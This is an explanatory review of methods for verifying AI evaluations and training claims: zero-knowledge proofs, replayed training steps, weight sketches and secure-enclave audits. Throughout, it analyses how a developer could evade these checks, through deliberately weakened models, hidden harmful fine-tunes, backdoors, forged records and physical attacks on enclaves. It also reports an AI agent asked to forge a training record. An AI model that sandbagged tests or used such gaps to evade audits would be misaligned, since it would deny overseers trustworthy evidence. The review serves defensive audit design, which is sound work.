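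A real proof would probably take longer than estimated. The researchers timed selected operations separately, using made-up numbers in matrices of the right size, and added up the results. They measured the matrix operations directly but estimated some of the nonlinear ones from measurements at other sizes. They did not time a complete proof for a real model.

The system's name, short for "zero-knowledge proof of training", is also misleading, because Liang and colleagues prove how well the finished model performs but not how it was trained. Their paper compares the system favourably with proofs of training, but those prove a different claim, which takes much more computation. One such system is ZkAudit, published in 2024 for auditing models without revealing them or their data. Liang and colleagues list it at 328 seconds for each training step of an image model with 3.5 million parameters.

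Systems that prove a language model produced a given answer offer a better comparison. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM (2024) was the first to handle a model with 13 billion parameters, taking roughly 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens. In a later test with a 7-billion-parameter model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte zkLLM proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

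*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) focuses on smaller models. Its system takes about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor to produce a proof for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *ZKTorch* (2025), a general-purpose system that also runs on ordinary processors, took 599 seconds for the same model, compared with 3,601 seconds for an earlier system on the same hardware.

The two fastest results for complete large models, FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, date from November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for a company to commit to a model and then prove that that model produced each response.

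| System | Model size (parameters) | Hardware | Text length | Proving time | Weights stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | GPU | 2,048 tokens | About 15 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, selected operations | 13 billion | One A100 | 512 tokens | 131 seconds | Yes, in the full design |
| Sable | 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Sable | 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | No |
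| FlashProve | 401 billion, 16 billion of them used per token | One H100 | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch of 24 | Yes |

Some of the improvement comes from newer chips, but Solberg estimates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token.

Sable's proofs leak information about the weights, so it does not solve the main problem in this kind of audit. Each proof reveals a small part of an encoded copy of the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all of them. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public. An auditor with suitable hardware could download such a model and run the test directly, but a proof would still help show which model an online service had used.

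FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but its proofs cover less. By default, each proof checks only the next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but to a looser standard. Solberg also notes that FlashProve does not check the random sampling of tokens and that it accepts a shortened reply as valid. Both gaps would help a developer that wants its model to look weak. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times normal inference.

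At these speeds, a simple test is affordable. If each of the 200 hacking questions took 4,096 tokens, including the answer, Sable would need about five hours on one chip. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, the proofs would cost about $13 in total. Proofs for the largest commercial models would cost more, but probably still not much.

Results on long tasks are harder to prove. An AI agent trying to break into a network may work for hours and produce far more than 16,384 tokens. Part of the proving work grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times longer takes more than ten times as long to prove. The agent also reads output from other programs, and a proof that the model responded correctly to that output does not show that the output was genuine.

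The auditor can reduce the work by asking for only some of the proofs. The developer first commits to all 200 answers, and the auditor then demands proofs of ten chosen at random. This would expose the developer more than 99% of the time if it had falsified 91 answers to hide a true score of 150, but only about 10% of the time if it had falsified two to hide a score of 61. South and colleagues suggest similar random challenges for models already in use.

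Lim and Yong reduce the computation needed to prove each answer by proving only randomly chosen layers of the model, and they have tried this once on a model with 70 billion parameters. If a developer tampered with one of 80 layers, a check of eight would have a 90% chance of missing it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* narrows the check further, to a path of individual neurons. Verification takes 12 milliseconds, but the proof reveals the weights along that path and provides little evidence about the rest of the calculation. Secure enclaves also require less computation, but the auditor has to trust the hardware.

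### What a proved score leaves open

A proof shows that the answers came from the committed model, but an auditor who has only the commitment, not the weights, cannot fine-tune the model to look for hidden abilities. If the developer trained the model to fail at hacking in general, it would also fail new hacking questions, and the proof of its low score would still be valid.

The questions may also be a poor test of the ability that matters. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, warn that test sets can contain errors and that a model with high accuracy may still have a backdoor. They propose proving a different measure, based on how much a model's errors on its training data increase after repeated small changes to its weights. In their experiments, this measure exposed some overfitted and backdoored models that looked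 fine on ordinary tests. But it requires training data that the developer could not have forged, and it was not designed to measure dangerous abilities.

The quantised copy may also behave differently from the model that customers use. On ordinary text, Sable's copy of a 32-billion-parameter model had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. If mismatches were independent, the two would write the same 20 tokens in only about 5% of cases. Different wording need not change the score, however, and copies of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. On the hacking test, a gap of that size would be three or four questions, which would matter only if the score were near the limit of 60.

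The researcher who made those quantised copies wanted them to be accurate. A developer that wants a low score has a reason to make a bad copy, and an auditor who cannot see the original weights may not notice. The auditor could compare the copy's answers with those of the public service, or insist that the company serve the quantised version to its customers. Song (2026) is trying to avoid the problem in *FlashProve-Next* by proving answers from the model as the company normally runs it. So far, a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model takes 450 seconds, and Song has not finished showing that this version of the proof keeps everything secret.

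The software and the underlying mathematics can also fail. Anthropic's researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but they only tested the code that implements it, so a bug there could let a false score through. A large quantum computer would break some of these systems, including Liang and colleagues'. Old commitments would still hide the weights, but a developer with such a computer could prove false scores.

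Finally, the developer may have committed to a model that it does not use. South and colleagues suggest that a customer who doubts an answer should be able to demand a proof that the audited weights produced it. Each proof covers only one answer, and outsiders cannot demand one for a model that only the company's staff use.

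## Proofs of how a model was trained

A developer may claim that it trained a model only on licensed data, that it kept the 200 hacking questions out of the training set, or that it did no further training after the safety tests. The finished model's answers are poor evidence for such claims about its training. For example, a model trained on stolen medical records may never repeat one.

Training on banned data can break the law even if the resulting model is harmless. If the training data includes test questions, the model's score on that test is meaningless. Undeclared fine-tuning is probably the most dangerous of the three, since a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Some regulations also depend on training history. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training to identify models that may pose systemic risks. *Zero knowledge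 verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that regulators rely on developers to report their own totals.

A developer can support its account of training by proving cryptographically that it carried out every step as declared, or by keeping records that let someone rerun parts of the training and compare the results.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of every step

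Training a neural network means repeating one step, often hundreds of thousands of times. The computer runs the model on a small batch of examples and measures its errors. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the errors, and adjusts the weights slightly. A proof of training has to cover all of this for every step.

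The developer commits to its data and starting weights, then proves that the declared training procedure produced the final model from them. The cryptography is much the same as in proofs of test scores. Garg and colleagues introduced these proofs of training in 2023 and demonstrated them on logistic regression. In a comparison by Liang and colleagues, the commitments for a model with about 1,000 parameters took an hour, and the proof took another ten minutes.

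*zkDL* (2023) extended the idea to neural networks. Its system runs on graphics chips and takes under a second to prove each training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. It saves time by combining the proofs for different layers and steps instead of working through them in order.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which folds the proof of each step into a single proof of all the training so far. The auditor checks one proof of about 1.4 megabytes in a tenth of a second, however long the training lasts. But the first version took 22 minutes per step to produce the proof for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Liang and colleagues list a later figure of about 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per step, a million steps proved one after another would take about 28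 years.

Splitting the work among many machines could shorten the wait but would not reduce the total computation. VGG-11 is also tiny by current standards. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, is about 40,000 times as large.

In another approach, which cryptographers presented at the CCS security conference in 2025, the developer proves only that its final model lies in the "optimum vicinity", meaning close to the mathematically best model for the committed data. The developer doesn't have to prove each training step, so the work doesn't increase with the number of steps. It also gains little by choosing convenient random numbers and then training honestly with them. But the approach suits simple models that have a single best solution. Nobody knows the best possible weights for a large language model, so a developer could not prove that its own weights are close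 to them.

Proofs are closer to practical use for fine-tuning. A common method called LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small add-on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system, VeriLoRA, takes two to four minutes to prove a step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A second system, from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips.

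The table shows what these rates would mean for a short training run of 1,000 steps. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time per step | Proving time for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Eight-layer network | 10 million | Under 1 second | Under 17 minutes |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 (images) | 10 million | About 15 minutes | About 10 days |
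| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 (images) | 3.5 million | About 5.5 minutes | About 4 days |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, add-on only | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes | 1.4–2.9 days |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | Language models, add-on only | Not reported | 17–31 seconds | 5–9 hours |

A company could reasonably wait three days for proof of an important fine-tune. Memory is also a constraint, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value, including the gradients. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The computation fits on a chip with 80 gigabytes only because the system handles one layer at a time.

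### What a proof of training leaves open

According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a valid proof rules out swapped examples, skipped or reordered updates, altered settings and breaches of agreed data quotas. The auditor learns none of the training examples or gradients, but it usually learns the training procedure because it has to know which procedure the proof covers. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that companies often treat this procedure as a trade secret.

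A proof also doesn't show where the data came from. A developer can commit to stolen records, label them as licensed, and still produce a valid proof that it trained on them. The auditor needs some way to search the data, and ZkAudit offers one. The developer first proves that the committed model came from the committed data, and auditors can later ask for calculations on the hidden data. An auditor might ask how many training examples contain one of its hacking questions. A search for exact wording would miss a paraphrase, so even a count of zero would not prove that the developer kept the questions out.

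### Replaying recorded steps

The second route needs much less cryptography. In Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints during training and records the settings and the order of the data. The auditor picks part of the run, loads the checkpoint saved at its start, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. The auditor needs suitable hardware and access to the weights and data, which a zero-knowledge proof would keep secret.

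Replaying everything would cost as much as training the model again, so auditors check a sample. Suppose the auditor replays each step with probability p, and the developer has falsified k steps. All k escape with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| False steps | 1% of steps replayed | 5% replayed | 25% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 25% |
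| 10 | About 10% | 40% | 94% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The length of the training run doesn't appear in the formula. If an auditor replays 1% of a million steps, it does 10,000 replays and still has only about a 10% chance of catching at least one of ten false steps.

The formula assumes that the developer commits to all its records before it can know which steps the auditor will choose, and that a replay always exposes a false step. The auditor also has to track abandoned runs, just as it does abandoned audits.

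### Rounding differences

Replaying a training run often fails to reproduce it exactly, even when the developer reported it honestly, because chips that add numbers in different orders round them differently. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. Another chip, working just as correctly, might add the two small numbers first to get 0.008, then round 1.008 up to 1.01. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so small differences can grow over a long replay.

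One solution is for the trainer to log its rounding decisions, which an auditor with a different chip can follow to get identical results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh did this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). "Optimistic" means that everyone accepts the trainer's result unless a check exposes a problem. The logs and checkpoints take up a lot of space. According to the *OVIG* paper (June 2026), this method requires over 1,100 times as much stored and transmitted evidence as the OVIG scheme.

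The other solution is to tolerate small differences. In Proof-of-Learning, the auditor accepts a replay if the weights end up close enough to the recorded ones. The limit has to allow for rounding differences, and a dishonest developer can make changes that stay within it. Researchers later found that forged records could pass the check.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's Proof-of-Training-Data (2023) uses a different kind of evidence. A language model briefly memorizes the examples it has just seen, so it does unusually well on them. An auditor with a series of checkpoints can use this effect to check whether the developer trained on the declared data when it said it did. But the effect appears on the declared data even if the developer also used other data. *Training Witnesses*, the most recent of these schemes, reports that the method is therefore unreliable at detecting added data.

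### Setting the tolerance

*OVIG* sets its tolerance by running the same training on ten types of chip from Nvidia and AMD and recording how far the gradients diverge between honest runs. In an audit, a committee replays part of the developer's run and calculates gradients from both its own final weights and the developer's recorded ones. It checks the whole spread of differences against the tolerance, from the smallest to the largest, because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a few weights.

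The designers calibrated the limits on the first 100 steps of training, then tested them on the next 3,000 honest steps. In the worst case, the limits rejected 0.43% of these steps. At that rate, an audit that checked 100 steps and allowed no failures would reject an honest developer about 35% of the time, assuming the failures were independent.

In practice, *OVIG* triples the limits, which protects honest developers but allows larger deviations. With the wider limits, it rejected honest training at most 0.1% of the time in most tests, but up to 1.1% of the time when limits from one dataset were applied to training on another. In tests, *OVIG* stopped four kinds of shortcut, such as skipping data or calculating less precisely, and one attack designed to stay within the limits while changing selected predictions. Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data each failed to stop that last attack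 in at least one setting.

*OVIG* is meant for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the full procedure and data, and most members of the committee must be honest. In an audit, the developer under suspicion would write the procedure, so the auditor would have to check that following it is safe. Someone other than the developer would also have to set the limits on deviations from it. *OVIG* is not designed to detect every deviation within those limits, and it does not cover attacks on the optimiser's state, the running information about past gradients that many training methods use to adjust the weights.

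The system adds 14.3% to the computation and can save one checkpoint for every 2,000 steps, which reduces storage almost 2,000-fold. But long intervals make it easier to miss a short burst of false steps. Suppose a run of 100,000 steps has 50 such intervals, and the committee replays five of them, or 10% of the training. If 300 false steps all fall in one interval, the committee has only a 10% chance of catching them. Replaying 10,000 single steps chosen at random would take about the same computation and would almost certainly catch at least one false step.

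To replay a single step, however, the auditor needs the model's exact state just before it. A copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, so storing one for each of 100,000 steps would require about 81 million gigabytes.

### Training Witnesses

Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma, who published *Training Witnesses* in September 2026, avoid most of this storage by replaying selected steps immediately, while the computer still has the necessary data. A recording program runs alongside the training on the developer's own machine. For each step:

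1. The program records a hash of the data batch, along with short summaries of the weights and the optimiser's state.
2. The training software carries out the step, and the program records summaries of the new weights and state.
3. The program uses these records to generate an unpredictable number, which decides whether to replay the step. In the main tests this happens 1% of the time.
4. If the program selects the step, it restores the earlier weights and state, runs the declared procedure and compares the results.
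5. The program signs the record and moves on to a new signing key.

Each record also contains a hash of the one before it, forming a hash chain. If the developer later alters the record of step 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the record of step 501. The weights at the end of each step must match those at the start of the next, so the developer cannot simply insert unrecorded training between two steps.

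The replay uses the same machine as the training, so rounding differences mostly disappear. In a small test, Liu and Sharma found that training gave exactly the same results with and without their system.

### Weight sketches

Recording billions of weights at every step would be too slow, so the program stores a hash of a much smaller "sketch". To make one, it multiplies the weights by fixed random numbers and adds up the results. Suppose a row of the model has the weights 3, 5 and 2, and the multipliers are 1, 2 and 3. The sketch is

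3 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 19.

Changing one weight always changes this total, but changing two can leave it the same, since the weights 5, 4 and 2 also give 19. The real system calculates many totals for each row. With 100 totals, a change to the row must alter at least 101 weights to leave them all the same. A change that the sketch misses is therefore spread across many weights, so a random check of individual weights is more likely to find it.

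An auditor who receives the model's final weights can calculate their sketch and look for it in the record. If the developer fine-tuned the model after the recording ended, the sketch will almost certainly not be there. Because the auditor needs the weights, this method is less private than a zero-knowledge proof.

The record also includes hashes of short passages from the training data. An auditor can hash its own test questions and look for a match without showing the questions to the developer. This would miss paraphrased questions, as other exact searches do. A developer might try to hide training data inside the software that carries out each step, so the system measures that software and limits its size.

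### Tests from 100 million to 2 billion parameters

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They split training of the largest model across two Nvidia H100 chips, which lets the system do some of its work while the chips exchange data. In this setup, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, and nobody has tested the system near that scale.

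The researchers swapped, added and removed training data. With 1% of steps replayed, the system almost always caught changes of a size that earlier research had found could corrupt a model. They also tried to alter the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model without changing its sketch, and the system detected every altered version they reported.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. If a false step also changes the optimiser's state, as training on undeclared data usually would, replaying the step catches it, so the guaranteed chance of detection is the full 1% per false step. For changes to the weights alone, the proof relies mainly on comparing one randomly chosen weight in each replay. If such a change had to affect at least 1,000 out of 2 billion weights, the guaranteed chance would be only about one in 200 million per false step. The experiments suggest the real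 chance is far higher, but they cover only the attacks the researchers tried.

### An obfuscated program on the developer's machine

In Liu and Sharma's threat model, the developer controls the training scripts, data, memory and storage. The recording program runs on the same machine and uses secret signing keys. A developer that extracted those keys could sign a false record, and the auditor would find nothing wrong with the signatures or the hash chain.

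In the practical version, the researchers obfuscate the program, scrambling its code so that it still works but is hard to understand or modify. They assume that the developer cannot imitate the scrambled program, copy its code for use elsewhere or change it without spoiling the record. They describe this as an engineering assumption that they have not proved.

It is risky for an AI audit to assume that the developer cannot break obfuscated software. Film and game companies have long used such software for copy protection, and determined attackers have often defeated it. An AI developer has skilled engineers, full control of the machine and as much time as it likes. It could practise on a copy of the program before starting the run that the auditor will examine.

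To test the program's security, Liu and Sharma gave it to an AI agent based on the model Kimi K3 and asked the agent to produce a false record that would pass. The agent failed after eight hours. This is mildly reassuring, but a company with a major launch at stake could spend months on the problem and use stronger models. Liu and Sharma acknowledge that they did not carry out a full professional security audit, and they call their protection of the Python software, which the recording program shares with the developer's code, "best-effort".

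The formal security proof assumes a safer version, in which the recording program produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, so there is no need to trust obfuscation. The figures of 1.19 and 1.11 are for the obfuscated version, and cryptographic proofs would probably make the system much slower.

The practical version is better suited to its original purpose, a public leaderboard where researchers can show what data they trained on, because few academics would spend months breaking an obfuscated program to improve their ranking. The practical version could also deter an opportunistic developer, but an auditor should not rely on it to stop a malicious one.

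### Evidence from outside the developer's machines

Peigné and colleagues propose collecting some of the evidence independently. The auditor would attach a network tap to the developer's data centre to hash the data passing between servers during training. The developer would also hash selected intermediate results at each step. When the auditor challenged a step, the developer would rerun it and give a zero-knowledge proof that the declared procedure produced both the recorded results and the observed traffic. Inventing a training run would be much harder if the records also had to match the auditor's observations.

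The proofs would use the same floating-point numbers as the training chips, so the developer would not need a separate copy of the model with rounded weights. To limit the computation, the auditor would check random entries from each large calculation. Checking 4,605 entries would almost certainly reveal an error if 1% of the entries were wrong, but the chance would be only about 0.5% if one in a million were wrong.

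The developer could also keep its training procedure secret, since the auditor would see only a hash of it. The proofs could include a running total of the computation used, which would help a regulator enforce a threshold such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that the system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. They cite an earlier estimate that put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. Most of the new estimate is the cost of making the chips round consistently, which they measured at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips. Large models often use an additional way of splitting work between chips, for which consistent rounding is currently much more expensive.

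Nobody has built the full system. Peigné and colleagues expect a usable prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. They say nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward part of a training step, for a model with at least a million parameters. Kaizen did this for a model with 10 million parameters in 2024, but with whole numbers, so the unsolved problem is presumably how to do it with the floating-point numbers that Peigné and colleagues use in their design. If that is impossible, they would have to rethink the whole approach.

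The first version would also exclude reinforcement learning and models that use only part of their network for each token, both of which are common in leading AI systems. The tap could not capture data moving between chips inside the same server.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design that also uses network taps and random samples from records the developer has already committed to. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, tentatively prefers to check the samples on computers isolated from any network, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they improve enough. An isolated computer could avoid much of the computation that the proofs require, but the developer would have to trust that its secrets could not leak.

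### Short, harmful fine-tunes

A short fine-tune is the hardest case for any method that checks a random sample of steps. Suppose a developer declares a run of 100,000 steps, ten of which it secretly used to weaken the model's safety training. With batches of 16, ten steps are enough to train the model on 160 harmful examples. An auditor who replays 1,000 random steps has about a 10% chance of catching at least one of the ten. The auditor would have to replay about 26,000 steps to have a 95% chance.

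A few dozen examples would fit into three steps, which the auditor would catch only about 3% of the time. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that the number of corrupted examples needed to attack a language model stays almost constant as models grow. The tests in *Training Witnesses* spread the false data evenly across the run, which made detection easier because more steps were false than if the data had been concentrated in a few.

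A 10% chance of detection is also a weak deterrent. By Aumann and Lindell's reasoning, the penalty would have to be more than nine times what the developer stood to gain. *OVIG* allows for a 0.5% chance that an honest trainer fails the audit, and its payoff formula raises the multiple to about 9.5. If a launch were worth $1 billion to the developer, the penalty would have to be about $9.5 billion, which few regulators can impose.

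The auditor can do better by checking some stages of training more thoroughly. Declared fine-tuning often takes far fewer steps than the original training, so the auditor may be able to replay all of it. For a LoRA fine-tune of 1,000 steps on a model with up to 13 billion parameters, the developer could instead prove every step in about three days. The auditor would still have only a 1% chance of replaying each harmful step hidden in the original training. Later training might weaken the effect of those steps, but some backdoors survive further training.

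The developer could also fine-tune a separate copy of the recorded model. If it used the copy only internally and never mentioned it, even replaying every recorded step would not reveal the copy.

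## Secure enclaves and who holds the hardware

Checking a test result with a secure enclave takes much less computation than using a cryptographic proof. An enclave is an area of a processor designed to keep out even the people who operate the machine, and a developer's model can run inside one at close to normal speed. The processor signs a report, called an attestation, stating which software the enclave is running. The auditor no longer has to take the developer's word for the answers, but it has to trust the company that made the processor and whoever controls the building where it sits.

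### An enclave audit step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to run the 200-question hacking test without showing the developer the questions, and the developer refuses to hand over its weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how an enclave can keep both secret.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor at the factory. The processor derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. An auditor can use the certificate to check that a signature came from a genuine chip, so the developer cannot pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. This protection fails if the secrets leak from the chip or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys.

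When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. Changing any layer, from the firmware to the program that runs the test, changes these hashes, called measurements. The developer therefore cannot secretly add a feature that copies the questions. But a measurement only identifies the software, and someone still has to check that the software is safe. An administrator could log in remotely to an ordinary operating system, for example, and alter the test program after it was measured, so an enclave needs a version with remote login removed.

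The processor then signs the measurements with its private key, which prevents the developer from forging them. The signed report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The auditor uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, so the operator cannot read the questions in transit.

Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), which need their own attestation. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works on Nvidia's chips. The GPU signs measurements of its own firmware. The auditor's software compares them with reference values that Nvidia publishes and checks that Nvidia hasn't revoked the chip's certificate. The processor and the GPU agree on a key and encrypt everything that passes between them.

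A genuine report could still be out of date. The developer might start the approved software in March, save the report and present it in June while running something else. To prevent this, the auditor sends a fresh random number, and the chip includes it in the report before signing. Getting a new report takes very little time. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) produced an attestation report in about 0.1 seconds and checked it in 5 milliseconds. They also tampered with the program, the report or the answer 210 times, and the check detected every change.

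The auditor also has to know which software a measurement corresponds to. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can rebuild it and compare the measurements. This stops the developer from publishing harmless code and running something else. The auditor can leave the rebuilding to others, because one honest person who gets a different measurement is enough to expose a substitution. Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because their code is secret. But these layers are the same for every customer, so the developer cannot use them to target a particular audit.

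The two sides send in the encrypted weights and questions only after these checks. The start-up measurements do not cover anything that arrives later, so the test program has to hash the weights itself and include the hash in its result. Otherwise the developer could load a different model. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that never leaves the chip, so an operator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

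Both sides may also want to hide some of their code, such as the developer's software for running the model or the auditor's scoring method. Trask and colleagues suggest that each side reveal most of its code and black out the rest. A tool then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The enclave runs the test once both sides have approved the code. It can sign a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the test program, so nobody can change the score afterwards. When the enclave shuts down, it destroys the temporary key, which makes any remaining data unreadable. Whoever hosts the machine can still switch it off, so the auditor should record every launch and make sure the developer doesn't see the score first. Otherwise, the developer could cut short an audit that went badly.

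Bicakci (2026) stresses in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that attestation certifies that the approved model processed the original input in the approved environment, not that the model made a good decision. In the hacking test, attestation would rule out false answers and hidden instructions, but a model that had learned to fail at hacking would still fail inside an enclave.

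An enclave can run any program that both sides approve, so the auditor could use one to fine-tune such a model on a few dozen solved problems, test the model again and release only the new score. A cryptographic proof of the original score doesn't allow this. The developer would need to check that the auditor's program could not leak parts of the weights through the results.

### The Attestable Audits prototype

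Researchers at Cambridge built a working version of such an audit in June 2025. In *Attestable Audits*, an enclave can first make the quantised copy of the model and attest that the copy came from the original by an agreed method. This stops a developer that wants a low score from making a deliberately bad copy. A second enclave tests the copy and publishes the result in a public log, which customers could later use to check which model is answering them.

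The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They ran it in Amazon Web Services (AWS) Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPUs, and rounded the weights to 4 bits to save memory. The table compares the enclave results with those from the same 4-bit copy on an ordinary processor and from a more precise 16-bit version on a GPU.

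| | Enclave | Processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Quality of summaries (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but running the model in it cost 2.2 times as much as on a processor without an enclave, mainly because it needed a larger machine. The researchers' figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the processor without an enclave. At their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

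Even so, a small audit would be affordable. At 4,096 tokens for each of the 200 hacking questions, the test would take about five days and cost about $48. The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. The enclave's copy scored 7.5 percentage points below the GPU version on general knowledge, mostly because of the rounding. A drop of that size on the hacking test would be 15 questions, so a model that should fail with a score of 70 would get 55 and pass, because the limit is 60.

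Amazon designed the enclave technology and also runs the data centres, so an auditor using this prototype would have to trust one company for both. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware. Anyone faking a score would then have to compromise every maker's enclave. But this increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose the weights and the questions.

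### The Double Blind Evals pilots

Trask and colleagues' approach grew out of a small trial in 2024. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They tested GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. The trial showed that the parts worked together, but neither side had a valuable secret to protect.

In the second trial, which Trask and colleagues reported in November 2026, Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. MLCommons had kept these prompts private, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI, the AI audit think tank, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model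 on its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 attached to an Intel processor in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of under 5% from a 2023 Nvidia article. Legal agreements and code reviews took more effort than the computing. The participants, including Google and AVERI staff, also wrote the paper, so it is not an outside assessment of the set-up's security.

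### Google's two roles

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave still requires trust. It protects its users as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker do not collude against them. This assumption is often reasonable, since a chip maker that helped one cloud company spy on its customers could lose the trust of every other buyer.

In the 2026 trial, Google owned the model and ran the cloud. The company with the most to gain from seeing the questions or improving the score therefore also controlled the machine. The trial also fell short of the researchers' own design in several ways:

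| Design | 2026 trial |
|---|---|
| Anyone can rebuild the software and compare measurements | Outsiders cannot reproduce the operating system's builds, because these require private signing keys |
| Each participant checks the attestation itself | Google's services signed and verified the attestation |
| Hidden code can use only approved functions | Google could not easily remove its proprietary code, so some code escaped both inspection and the approved list |

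There were partial safeguards. The operating system's source code is public, outsiders have validated the process for building it, and Google publishes the expected measurements. AVERI also knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement.

The trial protected the prompts well against accidents. In an ordinary test, an engineer might save the prompts in a log that later ends up in training data, and the enclave makes this much less likely. The trial also made cheating harder for a few dishonest employees, who would have had to get around systems run by other teams. But AVERI had no independent way to rule out cheating by Google itself. Uninspected code handled the prompts, and Google provided the assurance that the enclave was running the right software.

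Google had little reason to cheat in a trial with a small model already on public sale. When a major launch is at stake, the auditor should at least check Intel's and Nvidia's signatures itself and use a cloud the developer does not own. The auditor would still need evidence that the developer serves its customers the same weights it audited.

### Physical access

Chip makers designed enclaves mainly to protect cloud customers from software attacks by hacked operating systems, dishonest administrators and other tenants. An AI developer, however, may own the data centre, so it can open the machine, practise attacks on identical ones for years and choose which one the auditor will use.

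In 2025, several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat its attestation. Intel and AMD, which make the processors in most servers, responded that their enclaves are not meant to prevent such attacks.

Some audit designs assume stronger protection than this. *Attestable Audits* counts people with physical access among the adversaries its design can resist, and Schambach and colleagues also assume an attacker who can probe the machine's memory. Encrypted memory stops someone who simply reads the memory chips, but it doesn't follow that an enclave can resist an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

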